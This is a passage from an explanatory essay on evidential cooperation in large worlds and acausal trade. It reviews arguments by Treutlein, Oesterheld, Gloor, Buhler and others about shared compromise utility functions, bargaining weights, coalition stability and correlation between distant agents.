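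For this to work, a great many civilisations have to value the same thing, be able to identify it by reasoning alone, and reward those who provide it. Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a norm that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. In his follow-up, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), he asks which moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would reach if they were all trying to give the same answer. They would reason only from the question itself and what they know of the pressures to survive and grow that shape successful civilisations.

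Beings shaped by similar pressures may well agree on some norms. But norms about boundaries mostly concern what a civilisation should leave alone, so they provide little basis for trading staples or cathedrals. The shared values might also depend on facts we can't access. One reviewer of Critch's essay suggested that most civilisations might, for some reason, really hate logarithmic spirals. There would then be a norm against them, and humans would be breaking it without knowing.

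## Would the agents who do cooperate share one utility function?

According to the efficiency argument, even agents who get past these obstacles and cooperate for profit, without any deal made before they existed, should jointly maximise one utility function. Treutlein states this argument most exactly, in a model he based partly on Armstrong's. The other writers in this part of the debate mostly ask what ECL requires of people, and their arguments need some adapting before they apply to the rooms.

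### Why different weights waste gains

Oesterheld argued for a common function using a simple example. Two agents in symmetrical positions can each take x units for themselves or give the other slightly more than x. If both favour their own values even a little, both will keep the x when the extra amount is small enough, and both will end up with less than they could have had. He was "moderately confident" that every biased compromise wastes gains, but he had no proof.

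Treutlein's proof depends on exchange rates, which the rooms can illustrate. Suppose both agents certainly exist and each counts the other's utility at 0.6 of its own. Each stops at a gift of 0.6, because beyond that point it would lose more utility than it thinks the other's gain is worth. But if each gave another 0.1, each would lose 0.065 and receive 0.1, so both would be better off. They can both gain because the exchange rates in the two rooms differ. At a gift of 0.6, gaining a unit of u₂ in the first room requires giving up 0.6 units of u₁, while giving up a unit of u₂ in the second room yields about 1.67 units of u₁.

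Further gains are possible until the two rates match. An agent that maximises a weighted sum keeps giving until the exchange rate in its room equals the ratio of its weights, so the two rates can match only if the agents use the same weights.

The proof requires utilities to add up across universes. That excludes an agent that cares about average happiness or, in Oesterheld's example, one that wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere but doesn't value a second. The proof also requires the set of outcomes each agent can bring about to have a smooth boundary. Where the boundary has a corner, agents with slightly different weights can make the same choice, so the difference in weights causes no loss.

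A common function doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits, either. In the rooms, the rates match whenever the two gifts multiply to 1. If A₁ gives 0.5 and A₂ gives 2, neither could gain more without the other losing, but A₁ is 1.875 better off than without trade and A₂ is 1.5 worse off. Both benefit only if u₂ has between about 0.79 and 1.26 times the weight of u₁.

### One function, different priorities

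Agents who share a utility function can still work on different things. In Treutlein's model with two types of agent and square-root returns, suppose each agent thinks any other agent has a 3/4 chance of being its own type. Under the Nash bargain, both types maximise the sum of the two types' expected utilities. Treutlein's formulas imply, though he doesn't say so, that each type then devotes 90% of its resources to its own values. In the table, 1 is what a type would get if every agent devoted all its resources to that type's values.

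| Share each type spends on its own values | Worth to each type |
|---|---|
| 100% (no deal) | 0.75 |
| 90% (Nash bargain) | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.71 |

Both types would rather have no deal than split everything evenly, because each type's expected utility depends on its own beliefs. The first type thinks three-quarters of agents are like itself, so it gives a lot of weight to what those agents do for its values. The second type thinks only a quarter of agents belong to the first type, so it expects little from their help. Under the shared sum, an agent of the first type therefore maximises 3u₁ + u₂ in its own universe, and an agent of the second type maximises u₁ + 3u₂.

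Armstrong's existing souls also share one function, although each agent gives only as much as its confidence in the other justifies. The shared function already includes each agent's doubts about the other, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the double decrease. Oesterheld makes the related point that a value system, however much weight it has, will hardly affect the choices of an agent that barely knows what that system recommends.

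### Setting the weights

One way to set the weights is to put every utility function on a standard scale and add them up. The simplest rule scores each agent's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. Oesterheld objects that under this rule a millionaire might have to spend half her fortune on a beggar's goals and get little back.

He also considers variance normalisation, which rescales the utility functions so that they all vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives a case where this fails too. Player 1 can raise player 2's utility by 3 by giving up 1 of its own. Player 2 has nothing to offer in return, since the only alternative to its favourite action would hurt both of them. The two utility functions vary equally across the four possible outcomes, so they get equal weight. Since 3 is more than 1, player 1 has to make the gift, which leaves it worse off than with no deal. The example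 is extreme, because player 1 already gets its best possible outcome without a deal, but variance normalisation can't account for this because it depends only on the functions' scales.

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome first and work out the weights afterwards. In an example he adapted from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount they devote to her. Bob's utility has diminishing returns, so producing x units of it in either place takes x²/2 units of the resource. If they ignore each other, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each devotes about 1.85 units to Bob and the rest to Alice, which raises Alice to 11.3 and Bob to 3.85. Both are then acting as if they were maximising Alice's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's. They share a utility function, but they could find the weight of 1.92 only by solving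 the bargaining problem.

Distant agents would also have to settle on the same solution without talking. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a focal point, an answer that people converge on because it stands out. It is simple, it follows from several plausible sets of axioms, and it gives the same outcome however anyone scales their utility function. He also found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival in Google Scholar searches, though he admits that this may be partly because Nash was famous and proposed his solution first. The paper counts also reflect only the work of human economists, so they may not show what distant agents would choose.

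Correlation between the agents doesn't determine which deal they reach. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent chooses what is best given what it believes its choice indicates about the others. He proves that any deal at least as good for everyone as no deal can be such an equilibrium. In the rooms, this includes the wasteful gifts of 0.6. If each agent believes that the other will match a gift of 0.6 but will otherwise give nothing, then 0.6 is the best gift for both.

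This considerably weakens the efficiency argument. Treutlein's theorem describes what agents must do if they are to capture all the available gains, but similar agents can all get stuck with a worse deal.

### Members who would do better alone

A deal is coalitionally stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution isn't always coalitionally stable. In his first example, players 1 and 2 can each do a lot for everyone, but player 3 can do very little for the other two.

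| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash solution for all three | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate alone | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Under the Nash solution, player 3 gains the most and gives the others nothing, so players 1 and 2 have good reason to leave and cooperate only with each other. The resulting payoffs of 5, 5 and 3 are stable, and all three players can still share a utility function that produces them. The Nash solution gives u₃ half the weight of each of the other two utilities. If all three players maximised u₁ + u₂ + 0.4u₃ instead, players 1 and 2 would help only each other, and player 3 would look after itself. Player 3 would then do no better than without a deal.

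Oesterheld would object to leaving player 3 out. He argues that ECL doesn't require reciprocity, because helping someone who can't help you is evidence that agents you can't help will help you. He also argues that if you find a trick for excluding others, you should expect others to exclude you. This is a good reply if players 1 and 2 might be in player 3's position in some other compromise, or if their choice is correlated with those of agents who could exclude them. But in the example, they know which players they are and have nothing to fear from player 3.

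Treutlein's other example is a bigger problem for a universal deal, because player 3 benefits when players 1 and 2 pursue their separate goals and loses when they work on a shared one.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| A deal that benefits all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate alone | 8 | 8 | 5 |

A stable deal has to give players 1 and 2 at least 8 each, or they will leave. Player 3 would get 15 without a deal, so a deal has to give player 3 at least that much to leave them no worse off. The three players can't meet both requirements, so no stable deal gives everyone at least what they would get without one.

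Treutlein does prove that, when utilities add up across universes, some stable deal always exists under a different assumption about outsiders. A group thinking of leaving must allow for the possibility that the outsiders will make whatever efficient deals suit the group least, though not that they will make threats. Player 3 then can't count on getting 15 by staying out, because players 1 and 2 may team up anyway. The outcome of 8, 8 and 5 therefore becomes stable, even though player 3 would have got 15 if nobody had cooperated.

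Because the double decrease brings increasing returns, agents have a reason to join the biggest network they can find, but in Treutlein's examples some of them have a reason to prefer a smaller one.

### From an exact function to rules of thumb

Gloor accepts that ideal cooperators would all follow one compromise function, but he thinks that working it out in detail and consulting it for every decision would take far too much effort and give very unreliable answers. He recommends rules of thumb, such as helping other value systems considerably when doing so sets your own goals back only a little, and not harming them for a small gain.

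He was particularly worried about asymmetries. Some values are more common than others, better known, or easier to promote from a distance, and their supporters have different skills. If agents in such different positions don't face the same decision, one agent's choice may not be evidence about another's. Gloor thinks whether they do depends on how abstractly they view the decision. They might all use the same method for choosing rules of thumb and still act quite differently.

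In practice, Gloor expects value systems to form clusters around shared projects. Value systems A, B, C and D might all favour one project, and E, F, G and H another, while A, F and H also share a third. An agent might do best by working on something its own cluster wants, which is evidence that agents in other clusters are doing the same. Adding more value systems doesn't automatically increase the gains, because each then gets a smaller share of everyone's attention. This looks a lot like Armstrong's partly overlapping networks, although Gloor still treats the single utility function as the ideal that the rules approximate.

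The rules can go wrong through what Gloor calls "superrationalizing", which means following a different rule from the one you think you are following. He illustrates this with two invented value systems: Straightforwardism, whose priorities most others share, and Complicatedism, whose priorities hardly anyone shares. A Straightforwardist may decide that she can reason crudely and just back popular projects, and assume that everyone else will do the same. But crude reasoning appeals to her because the popular projects are hers. A Complicatedist has no such motive, so the Straightforwardist's choice is poor evidence of what a Complicatedist will do.

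Complicatedists can make the opposite mistake of working on the popular projects themselves. If even they do this, they can hardly expect anyone else to help them. Gloor suggests that people sometimes pick an unfamiliar value system at random and learn what would benefit it. He concedes that his practical proposal could go wrong in so many ways that it isn't obvious it would produce any gains.

### Does similarity replace prediction?

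ECL is supposed to need less knowledge of one's partners than other acausal trade. Oesterheld explains its appeal with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate by adding $2 to everyone else's payoff or to add $5 to their own. They get $38 each if all cooperate and $5 each if none does. A player needn't be certain that the others will match her choice. Cooperating pays if it makes each of the other 19 a little over 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate, since 19 × $2 × 0.132 is about $5.

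In the discussion of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a 2024 FAQ by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, one writer suggests a way that ECL differs from classic acausal trade. A classic trader usually wants to verify that the other agent is cooperating, but in ECL you don't, and learning a lot about the other agent may even be bad for you. The writer wasn't sure how to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that, as Oesterheld puts it in a section heading, "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In the game, if a player had already read the other 19 replies, her own choice would tell her nothing new about them, and she would have no reason left to cooperate.

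But ignorance only helps with *whether* the others will cooperate. An agent still has to know what they want in order to help them, and it needs to know what they can do and what they believe in order to find the right weights. Treutlein, who sees no difference in principle between ECL and acausal trade, adds that an agent can't simply work out what its choice implies about the others and then choose, because the others are trying to work out the same thing about it, and what it should infer about them may depend on how it has committed itself to respond. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's report, said that this problem was among his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

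Armstrong's traders use functional decision theory, so they have to ask what would follow if their own decision procedure gave a different output. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argues that the theory is ill-defined because there are no facts about what a computation would have returned instead. The post sets aside evidential versions of the theory. Treutlein's model uses evidential decision theory, so it doesn't require such facts, but the agent must have sensible beliefs about which other agents' choices its own choice is evidence about.

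Those may mostly be agents who want the same things. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argued that we should plausibly expect agents to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Treutlein's model gives an idea of how much this would matter, because he shows that doubting whether the other type will cooperate has the same effect as thinking that type rarer. Suppose half of all agents share your values and all of those are correlated with you. With square-root returns, this is how much you would spend on the other half's values:

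| Share of the other half correlated with you | Share of your resources that you give |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| One in three | 10% |
| One in nine | 1.2% |

Jim Buhler makes a similar case at length in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), though he warns that it may no longer reflect his views and says that DiGiovanni makes the case better. He argues that for two agents' choices to be tied together, they must accept the same decision theory, process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. When agents meet these conditions, he thinks the cause is most likely a common origin, which will usually have shaped their values as well. He imagines Alice after lunch, playing a prisoner's dilemma against herself before lunch and against a random believer in ECL from elsewhere in the multiverse. Her choice is surely more likely to match her earlier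 self's than the believer's.

An earlier Alice is surely more likely to be correlated with Alice than any one stranger is, but ECL depends on how many there are of each. If strangers outnumber near-copies of Alice by enough, most of the agents correlated with her could be strangers, even if any particular stranger is almost certainly not correlated with her.

Buhler has another argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. Strangers' choices can become tied to Alice's in only a few specific ways, so the values of those strangers may not be typical of people who believe in ECL, and she can't easily find out what those values are. He concludes that her compromise utility function should probably be the same as her original one.
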